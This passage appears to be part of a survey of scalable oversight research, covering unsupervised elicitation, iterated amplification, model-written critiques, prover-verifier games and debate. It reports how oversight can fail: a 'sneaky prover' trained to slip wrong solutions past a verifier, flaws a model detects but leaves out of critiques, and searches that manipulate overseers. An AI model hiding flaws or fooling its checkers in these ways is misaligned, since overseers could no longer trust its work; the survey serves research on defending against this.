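Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to separate the two behaviours by describing in each prompt how suggestible the model's evaluator was. A 7-billion-parameter model had to judge a user's answers to one-digit additions. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, with s between 0.5 and 1.5. At test time, the prompt described a strict evaluator of a kind that had not appeared in training.

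After training with the descriptions, the model accepted an average of 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent after training without them. In three of the nine runs, however, it kept its original tendency to agree. The method also requires the developer to know how the evaluator errs. Honesty already earned more reward whenever s was below 1, but it would never earn more if tampering were undetectable.

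### Stress tests with a rival concept

Researchers had already found that an older unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), picks up the wrong concept. CCS, introduced in 2022, trains a probe on a model's activations to give confident and opposite answers to a claim and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can meet these conditions. For example, a probe could answer "true" to every claim that mentions a cat and "false" to its negation, and do the reverse for all other claims, regardless of which claims are true. In their experiments, such methods seemed to find whatever feature was most prominent.

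*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods, including CCS, repeated prompting with the model's own predictions, and probes trained on correct labels for an easier task. It did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model.

In one experiment, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Changing the punctuation of a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

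Another experiment used political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. Nearly every method prompted to judge factual accuracy gave labels that matched political leaning better, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many probes. On a set of online comments, most methods prompted to find sexually explicit ones gave labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

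Unbalanced training data also caused trouble. Real data may contain very few examples of what a developer wants to detect, so the researchers trained the methods on sequences of computer commands of which 99 or 100 percent were safe. They then measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing scores 50 percent. The only method to score above 75 percent was the probe trained on an easier task, and that probe was not trained on the unbalanced data. It scored 87 percent with a 70-billion-parameter model but 67 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one.

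The methods also produced confident scores for questions that have no correct answer. On a mix of mathematics solutions and political value judgments, the scores for the value judgments were about as extreme as those for the mathematics.

Canavan and colleagues tried to overcome these problems by combining many probes or by adding correct labels from an easy task. Both helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably. The results may even overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

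### Which condition matters most

Consistency helps the least in selecting the right concept. Reversed labels, the cat probe and widely shared false beliefs can all be consistent. Consistency mainly stops the search from giving every claim the same label. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, this happened almost every time on Alpaca.

The experiment with the professor is the clearest evidence about the other two conditions. The problems and the model's knowledge of mathematics stayed the same, but adding one sentence lowered accuracy. A concept therefore has to be more salient than every rival. Larger models may represent the truth more clearly, and ICM came closer to correct labels on TruthfulQA with the larger Llama model. But larger models also represent human beliefs more clearly, and these experiments do not show which of the two becomes clearer faster.

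The elicitation hypothesis claims that the model has the knowledge and that a weak signal is enough to bring it out. The results support the first claim much better than the second. In an informal test described in *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, Claude Opus 4.6 got an exercise from an Ancient Greek textbook wrong by default, but could do it correctly after some prodding from its user. The challenge was to get the right answers without knowing any Greek. One attempt described in the comments on *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* used about $100 of computation and failed. Only a newer model, Opus 4.7, solved the exercise, on its first try. This is a single exercise, but nobody got Opus 4.6 to solve it without already knowing Greek.

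Unlike coherence, weak labels can indicate which concept the developer wants. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 political statements for accuracy and is right 60 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to politics. Its labels match the truth on 600 statements and political leaning on about 500, a gap easily large enough to tell the two concepts apart. If the teacher instead tends to believe whatever its own side says, its labels could match political leaning better than truth, and training on them would then favor political leaning.

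Without correct answers, a developer would see coherent and confident labels in both cases. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could test the method on real violations beforehand, so it might appear to work until it failed catastrophically.

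## Iterated amplification: breaking hard tasks into checkable parts

Iterated amplification tries to improve the overseer's judgment, unlike weak-to-strong training and unsupervised elicitation. A person who cannot answer a hard question may still be able to split it into easier ones, have copies of a model answer those, and combine the results. If the combined answer is better than the one the model would give on its own, the developers can train the model on it and repeat the process with the improved model.

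*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. One of its examples is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Seeing how each design turns out would take about ten years, so a person could instead ask one copy of the model to compare the costs and another to compare how useful the designs are. The question about costs splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person then decides how much each consideration matters. No outside score defines a good answer, so the model has to learn what counts as good from how the person combines the parts.

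### The training loop

Each round has four steps:

1. The overseer takes a question and asks the current model a simpler one that would help.
2. A copy of the model answers, and the overseer asks further questions up to a fixed number.
3. The overseer combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to give that combined answer directly.

The next round uses the improved model in step 2. At first the model answers at random, so the overseer can correctly answer only the questions they could have answered alone. The model learns those answers, which lets the overseer answer slightly harder questions. To save the overseer's time, a second model learns to imitate how the overseer splits questions and combines answers, and then produces the training data.

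In one of the paper's test tasks, the model gets a table that maps each number to another and has to find where a number ends up after several steps. Suppose part of the table runs 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 9, and the question is where eight steps from 1 lead. The overseer's only technique is to split a sequence of steps in half. The model can already answer two-step questions.

**Round 1.** To answer the eight-step question, the overseer asks the model where four steps from 1 lead. The model cannot yet answer four-step questions, so this attempt fails. But the overseer can answer four-step questions by combining two-step answers. Two steps from 1 lead to 7, and two steps from 7 lead to 8, so four steps from 1 lead to 8. The model trains on many such answers, with different tables, until it can answer four-step questions directly.

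In round 2, the overseer returns to the eight-step question. The model now answers that four steps from 1 lead to 8 and that four steps from 8 lead to 9. The combined answer, 9, is correct, and the model trains on eight-step answers.

Three more rounds would take the model to 64 steps, although the overseer never combines more than two answers. In the actual experiment, the rounds overlapped and all the steps ran at the same time.

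### Models that help to evaluate

In recursive reward modelling, models help a person judge work rather than answer parts of a question themselves. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start with an agent whose task is simple enough for a person to judge unaided. That agent then helps the person judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. One simple form of this help is a critique that a model writes for a human rater.

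Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. It would take a person far too long to read a whole novel for every reward, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, so developers can train the assistants with ordinary human feedback. The person then rewards the novelist based on the assistants' reports.

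This works only if judging the novel is easier than writing it, and if each assistant's job is simpler than the one it helps to judge. The reports also have to cover everything that matters. If none assesses originality, for example, the novelist can earn full reward for a copied plot. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the division leaves out.

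### How errors add up

Both methods need a task that splits into parts the overseer can handle and a training step that preserves the quality of the combined answer. They also need errors not to accumulate. A developer can partly check the training step without ground truth by comparing the trained model's answers with the combined answers it imitates. The developer can also measure reliability on individual parts where some of the correct answers are known. It is much harder to check whether a split has left something out.

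Suppose a task has 100 parts, the answer depends on all of them, and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that every part is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the model would have to get each part right about 99.9 percent of the time. The developer could also have three copies of the model answer each part and take the majority answer, or add a checker.

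| Arrangement | Chance that all 100 parts are right |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each part | 37% |
| Majority of three, with independent errors | 97% |
| Majority of three, with half of each copy's errors common to all three | 60% |
| Majority of three, with identical errors | 37% |
| A checker that catches nine errors in ten and orders a new attempt | 90% |

Voting therefore does little to correct systematic errors, and copies of one model are likely to share many of them. The figure for the checker depends on it raising no false alarms and on a new attempt being as reliable as the first. Errors also matter less in some tasks than in this example. For instance, a poor estimate of one maintenance cost might not change which transport design is better.

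Errors can also grow from round to round. A 64-step answer in the table task is built from 32 two-step answers. If each of those were right 99 percent of the time and training removed no errors, the 64-step answer would be right about 72 percent of the time. Training might remove some scattered errors, as it did for students of an erratic teacher, but the model would learn the systematic ones.

In EleutherAI's *factored cognition*, an early test of GPT-3 on nested arithmetic, mistakes became more frequent as the nesting got deeper. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate in recursive reward modelling. If developers could keep those errors within bounds, each agent's reliability would support the next one's, as in a proof by induction.

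### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five algorithmic tasks, including the table task and finding the shortest path between two points in a network. They used a short program as the overseer and compared the resulting models with models trained on correct answers.

Amplification solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown in training and about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

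Errors accumulated only slightly. On the table task, the overseer and model together were a little less accurate at each level than the model alone was one level below, because they needed several of the model's answers to be right. The model was in turn less accurate than the combined answers it imitated. Some of the splits included checks. In the shortest-path task, the overseer rejected the model's answer if the next point it proposed was not connected to the current one.

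These results show that the loop can be stable without correct answers to the hard questions. They are no evidence that people can split realistic tasks, because the program already had a valid way to split each question. It also received correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where a single step leads.

### Tests with people

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can solve complex problems by splitting them into parts that make sense on their own, so that someone can work on one part without knowing what the whole is for. The research organisation Ought tested versions of it with people in place of models.

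In late 2018, 103 programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming problems. As Goldhaber and Evans describe in *solving math problems by relay*, each player had ten minutes and then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. A person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so people working alone might have solved at least 32 in the same 48 hours.

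A chain of 41 people failed to solve one problem, probably because nobody had time to find a mistake in a single line of code. One participant made the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In other turns, that participant spent all ten minutes reading the problem and a long record of earlier attempts. Goldhaber and Evans caution that they did not run a controlled comparison and that the players were inexperienced and spread thinly over many problems. The relay also passed a whole problem from person to person, whereas amplification would divide it among copies that work on separate parts.

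A later experiment by Ought (2020) came closer to that structure. An expert read a film review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then supported it with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

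Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 11 of 49 claims, and 10 of those were true. However, it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought also chose the pass mark after seeing the results. With another plausible pass mark, only 60 percent of the accepted claims were true, and overall accuracy was 59 percent, compared with 51 percent for rejecting every claim.

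The mistakes show that a judge who sees one part at a time can miss evidence scattered through a text. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The full review made clear that the characters were immature adults, but no short quotation captured this. The quotations offered as support called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to confirm the claim.

### Book summaries and later tests

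OpenAI tried a form of the method on a realistic task, summarising novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided novels into short passages and trained GPT-3 to summarise each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at every level. They did not have to read the book, and doing so would have made each judgment more than 50 times as expensive.

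The researchers tested the best models on 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 percent scored 5. On average, that model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

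Whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single level because errors from each level carried over into the next. Raters could not catch these carried-over errors because they compared each summary only with the text it summarized. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand in a dance. Given only that passage, the model wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A rater one level up would see the marriage proposal in the text being summarized and approve a summary that repeated it.

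More training at the upper levels did not help. Models trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the last whole-tree model was worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues also left out the final step of amplification, in which a single model learns to summarise a book directly.

Four years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. The book experiment is only a partial exception, because it split the task in a fixed way and had no final training step. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) adapts the idea to help non-experts say what they want. Its system turns a complex task into a tree of small decisions, asks the user only to pick or rank options,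 and applies those preferences to later decisions. The user never has to understand the whole task, but their separate choices might not produce a result they want.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which delegating parts of a task helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The parts covered what a conversation was about, but none addressed whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so better answers to them would not have fixed the problem. This exception is worrying because an overseer would most need help with that kind of judgment.

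### Does expert thinking split into parts?

Sceptics doubt that most expert work divides this way. On an engineering project, the best fix for a laser problem may be to change the software that processes the laser's signal, and someone who knows only about the laser would not think of it. Team members find such solutions by explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlaps heavily. If the work were split among many more people who each spent only a few minutes on it, nobody would know enough to notice them.

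A similar difficulty arises when one person knows the goal and another has the expertise, as when a business owner knows what a contract should achieve but needs a lawyer to write it. Sceptics expect the two to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also trained in law, even though both want a good result. They accept that some work splits well, such as work on a production line. But a hard task may need hundreds of splits, and one essential part that can't be split can block the whole task.

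Christiano and colleagues reply that the collaboration does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10 percent better than one copy alone, their answer is still worth training on. Copies of a model can also work one after another, and they do not compete for pay or promotion as employees do. The trained model does not have to break tasks into parts itself, because the splitting is only a way to produce its training data.

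The relay experiment weakens the point about competition. Its players already had a common goal, and they struggled because it is hard to pass on an understanding of a problem in ten minutes. Copies of a model might do better, since they can read long notes quickly and developers can train them to work in a shared way. The reply about thinking in parts is also incomplete. If no combination of parts contains the engineer's insight about the software, the training data will not contain it either, and the model would have to come up with it unprompted.

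### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Even a group that solves the problem might not serve its overseer's purposes. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, imagines many copies of a well-meaning agent that starts out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then stops running. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. Each copy might follow instructions it does not understand, like a clerk carrying out one step of a computer program by hand. The group might then produce the invention, but no copy would know whether its work served a good or bad purpose, so their good intentions would not affect the result.

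The copies could instead search for whatever answer they would approve of most. Yudkowsky expects a powerful search of that kind to find answers that manipulate the copies. Honest copies could also pass a persuasive mistake up the tree, where it might displace a correct but less persuasive answer. Debate has a related problem, because some arguments have flaws that nobody can locate.

Yudkowsky sees promise in imitation, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. But he argues that imitating someone perfectly takes more ability than outperforming them, just as it is harder to play Go exactly like a particular master than to beat him. A model capable of perfect imitation would already be dangerous, while an imperfect imitation could differ from the person in ways nobody can detect.

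Christiano replied in the same document and agreed that the difficulties are real. He thinks a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimising for the wrong goal, so he wants to start with weak agents that do no such optimising, combine them in ways that introduce none, and repeat. He does not claim that good parts always make a good whole. Whether the method can produce a highly capable system depends on how well thinking can be split into parts, and he proposed testing that on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expect different results.

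Christiano also agreed that imitation will be imperfect and cannot guarantee safety. His plan adds a more capable overseer that can examine the model's reasoning, and methods for finding the situations where the model would behave worst. He calls both additions hard problems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a similar combination, in which a person assisted by the model inspects it again whenever its training target changes. The more capable overseer in Christiano's plan would come from amplification, so if one round produces an untrustworthy model, the next round's overseer will depend on that model's help.

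## Model-written critiques for human evaluators

A model can read a finished piece of work and point out possible flaws, leaving a person to decide which of them are real. This is simpler than amplification, which requires an overseer to split up a task and combine the answers. It is supposed to work because confirming a flaw that has been pointed out is easier than finding it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, gives an example. A one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken the way the service authenticates its users. A model reviewer flagged the fault, which Anthropic describes as easy to read past but "obvious once pointed out". The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.

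The critic doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the person can reject a false critique. But the method works only if the critic finds flaws the person would miss, the person can confirm them, and the benefit of catching them outweighs the harm from false alarms.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The main experiments with people used models much weaker than today's best, so the results are better evidence of how the method works than of how well it would work now.

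In their 2022 trial of sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues used a general chatbot with 52 billion parameters rather than a dedicated critic. Participants could question it however they liked, for example by asking about each answer option separately and restarting the conversation in between. With its help, their average accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent on MMLU and from 49 to 77 percent on the time-limited reading questions. The chatbot alone reached 66 and 67 percent with the best prompting method.

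These averages cover only eight people, because the researchers left out two participants who did better alone than the chatbot. The experiment measured only final answers and did not count flaws found or invented. It does show that people can trust a model too much. When the participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they could not check them.

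In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people then looked for problems, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model. The researchers counted both valid and invalid critiques.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Readers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
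| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid critiques barely changed, but readers submitted more critiques overall, which implies that invalid critiques also increased, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, readers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code and trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described it. They then ranked several model-written critiques of the code. They could tell which critiques had caught the bug because they already knew about it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings.

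CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors working alone, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than those working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though more than contractors without help. The contractors therefore helped CriticGPT mainly by removing false alarms. The paper shows the rates behind these comparisons only in charts.

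CriticGPT also helped with answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem in one of these answers, a contractor who saw the critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6 percent of the time. Part of the difference probably comes from selection, since the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

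OpenAI did not train a model on the assisted judgments in either experiment. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would produce a better model, but they warn that critics could introduce systematic errors of their own.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities in the same model: producing an answer, detecting that an answer is flawed, and articulating the flaw in a critique. To put them on one scale, they had the model write two answers to each question and measured the quality of the answer chosen in three ways:

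- **Producing:** take either answer at random.
- **Detecting:** take the answer that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Articulating:** have the model criticise both answers and a person judge the critiques, then take the answer with the less serious confirmed flaw.

Detecting gave better results than producing, except on tasks the model could not do at all. Detecting also beat articulating on summaries and a logic puzzle, which suggests that the model had information about flaws that its critiques left out. Articulating did better than detecting on addition and reading comprehension. The gap between detecting and articulating on summaries stayed about the same as models grew. Part of that gap may have little to do with flaws, because a model could recognise a careless author's writing style without knowing what was wrong with a particular summary.

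An overseer who relies on a model's critiques can miss flaws that the model detects but cannot explain convincingly. Suppose a model writes 100 flawed answers, detects the flaw in 80 of them, and can explain it convincingly in 50. The overseer penalises those 50 and rewards the other 50 as if they were sound, including 30 whose flaws the model detected. Further training then favours the kinds of flaw that critiques do not explain. The overseer would see fewer confirmed flaws and might conclude that the answers were improving.

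The developer could show the overseer the model's estimate that an answer is flawed, even without an explanation. But an overseer who acts on an unexplained warning is relying on the model's judgment and cannot tell whether the warning is correct.

### Training answers to be easy to check

A developer can also try to make the work itself easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could verify. There are three roles, and the large model plays two of them, depending on its prompt:

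- The **helpful prover** earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- The **sneaky prover** earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
- The **verifier**, the small model, learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.

For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions. V is the verifier's score for one solution minus the batch average. If V is positive, the reward is V when the solution fits the prover's role and −V when it does not. If V is zero or negative, the reward is −1 either way. For example, a wrong solution with a V of 0.8 gives the sneaky prover a reward of 0.8 and the helpful prover a reward of −0.8. In each new round, the researchers retrain the verifier from its starting point on a mixture that includes solutions from earlier rounds, so it learns to catch the tricks that worked before.

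To test whether this helped people, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors' judgments became slower and less accurate. With the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they did as well as they had on solutions from the model before training, although the helpful prover now solved many more problems.

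The prover trained for legibility still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest it might shrink if one model solved the problem however worked best and another rewrote the solution for readers.

The method needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. A developer would have to train on such problems and hope that the clear style carries over to other tasks. The researchers did not test whether it does. The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

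The game also trains a model to hide mistakes. In later rounds the sneaky prover's errors became subtler and contractors caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The researchers suggest using the sneaky prover's flawed solutions to train critics, much as McAleese and colleagues used inserted bugs.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, a critique of that critique might help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 university graduates. Some people answered exam questions. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, a person read two of these critiques along with the original answers, then gave their own answer.

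Accuracy rose with each level, but so did the effort required. The last column of the table shows the accuracy when several first-level critics vote, using the same total effort as one critique of critiques. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
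| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

The second level beats the vote by 4 points at most. With 64 questions per task, that is fewer than three questions.

The evidence is weaker still when models write the answers and critiques. On harder mathematics and English questions, two Qwen models outperformed the participants. Reading the models' answers helped the participants a great deal. A second level helped further in three of four settings, but a third lowered accuracy in three of the four.

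Models mostly failed when they did the whole task without humans. On difficult questions, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters reached the right answer 55.5 percent of the time after reading one correct and one incorrect answer, but only 1.1 percent of the time after reading two incorrect ones. Adding levels of critique is unlikely to help if each critic mostly endorses what it reads. These models were small even for early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

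### Model reviewers in real use

Software developers now use model critics routinely. At Anthropic, the share of proposed code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after the company introduced a team of reviewing agents. Its engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the agents' findings as incorrect. At OpenAI, code authors changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the model reviewer's comments, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

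Studies of open-source projects report a wider range. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* that developers accepted 36.4 percent of comments from CodeRabbit, a popular model reviewer, rejected 56.3 percent and discussed the rest. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied three other reviewers in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* and classified about 71 percent of their comments as useful. Incorrect suggestions were among the most common reasons developers gave for leaving a comment unresolved.

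Much of this variation comes from what the researchers counted. Lin and colleagues included only comments that drew a reply, about 9 percent of the total, and developers may reply more often when they disagree. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved, which does not require a change to the code. Anthropic's figure probably understates false alarms, since an engineer can ignore a bad finding without marking it. None of these rates measures how many flaws the reviewers missed.

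At OpenAI, developers made changes after 53 percent of the reviewer's comments on human-written code and 46 percent of its comments on code written entirely by Codex, the company's programming agent. The reviewer is the same underlying model as Codex, so it may miss some of the errors Codex makes. But developers might also respond differently to comments on code they did not write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, though they found its performance dropped faster on model-written code when they gave it less time to think.

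### Testing the conditions

Planted flaws can show whether a critic finds problems that people miss and whether people can confirm them. But McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs differ considerably from a model's natural errors. Their code samples were also usually short, whereas a real bug may be spread across many lines. OpenAI tested its newer reviewer on natural flaws, but only those that people had already confirmed, so the test could not assess new findings.

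The cost of false alarms is easier to estimate. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to report findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a bug would take 60 minutes to fix later, checking a report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A report is then worth reading if it has at least a 23 percent chance of being correct. If checking takes 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 54 percent. The critic therefore has to be right more often as the work becomes harder to check. For the reviewer it gives to developers, OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms. It tolerates more false alarms in the automated checks it uses for training, where missed errors matter more.

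As models get larger, their critiques might become more useful or harder to confirm. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise those summaries improved faster. The researchers saw no strong reason to expect this trend to continue, and they had not trained the models with reinforcement learning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments with model judges in which a single critique provided most of the benefit of debate, but only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

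People do not always do that checking, and a critique cannot improve their judgment if they never look at the work. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. According to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), many AI-written code changes receive no review, and automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does take place. People often direct the agent instead of examining the code independently.

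## Debate as a formal proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed turning the chain of critiques and counter-critiques into a game. Two models argue against each other until they reach a point simple enough for a person to judge, and training rewards the winner.

### The game

The literature usually calls the two models Alice and Bob. In the simplest version, they play as follows:

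1. Both receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss.

The models improve by playing against each other, much as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, a developer can ask for an answer without running a debate.

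Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who heard only the opening answers might have picked Bali without thinking of passports, and one who also heard Alice's reply might have picked Alaska. The debate ends when the losing model can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

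Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali would still have been a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument. Amplification answers every subquestion the overseer asks, whereas a debate examines only the points the two models dispute. A model can win by pointing out one flaw, even if its opponent has made several good points.

Debate rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, both models should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting. Their experiment used a classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing agents chose the pixels. Later experiments used language models and longer texts.

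### Finding a false sum in ten rounds

In a simple example of the game, Alice and Bob dispute the sum of 1,024 numbers. The true sum is 50,000, but Alice claims it is 50,100. In each round, Alice states the sum of each half of the disputed numbers, and Bob picks a half whose stated sum is wrong.

| | Numbers in dispute | Alice's claim | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,024 | 50,100 | 50,000 |
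| After round 1 | 512 | 25,400 | 25,300 |
| After round 2 | 256 | 12,650 | 12,550 |
| After round 10 | 1 | 147 | 47 |

The judge checks in each round that Alice's two halves add up to her previous claim. After ten rounds, the judge looks up the one remaining number, sees 47, and rules for Bob. Alice could have spread her error over both halves, but the two errors would still have to add up to 100, so at least one half would be wrong. If she had told the truth from the start, the last number would have matched her claim whichever halves Bob picked.

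If one number on Alice's list is wrong, a judge who checked ten numbers at random would find it only about 1 percent of the time. With debate, doubling the length of the list adds just one round. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below a very large number. If that number is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds and ends with a single number for the judge to test.

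The example works because the judge can look up the disputed number in a list that neither model can alter, and because Bob can find out which half is wrong. Debate is useless if the evidence stays hidden, as when two models argue about a coin that nobody reveals. The requirement that Bob be able to find the error is less obvious, and it turned out to be a serious problem.

### Why a limited judge can settle very hard questions

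The theory of debate builds on interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a reliable checker with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Debate adds a second prover that argues the other side.

To see how much this adds, replace the human judge with a program H whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The set of questions the judge can settle grows with the number of statements:

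| Statements | What the judge can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer alone | P |
| One | Questions with an answer the judge can check | NP |
| Two | Whether Alice has a proposal that survives every reply from Bob | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | Anything solvable with a polynomial amount of memory | PSPACE |

In symbols, Alice wins the longest kind of debate when

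∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

Alice can win a debate on question q if she has a first statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge rules for her. Every problem in PSPACE has this form, so a suitable judge can settle it if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE contains far harder problems than P does, although nobody had proved this when the paper appeared.

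The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always choose the best statement, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the question has an exact definition. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. They take it to mean that the judge need not be the limiting factor, and they do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

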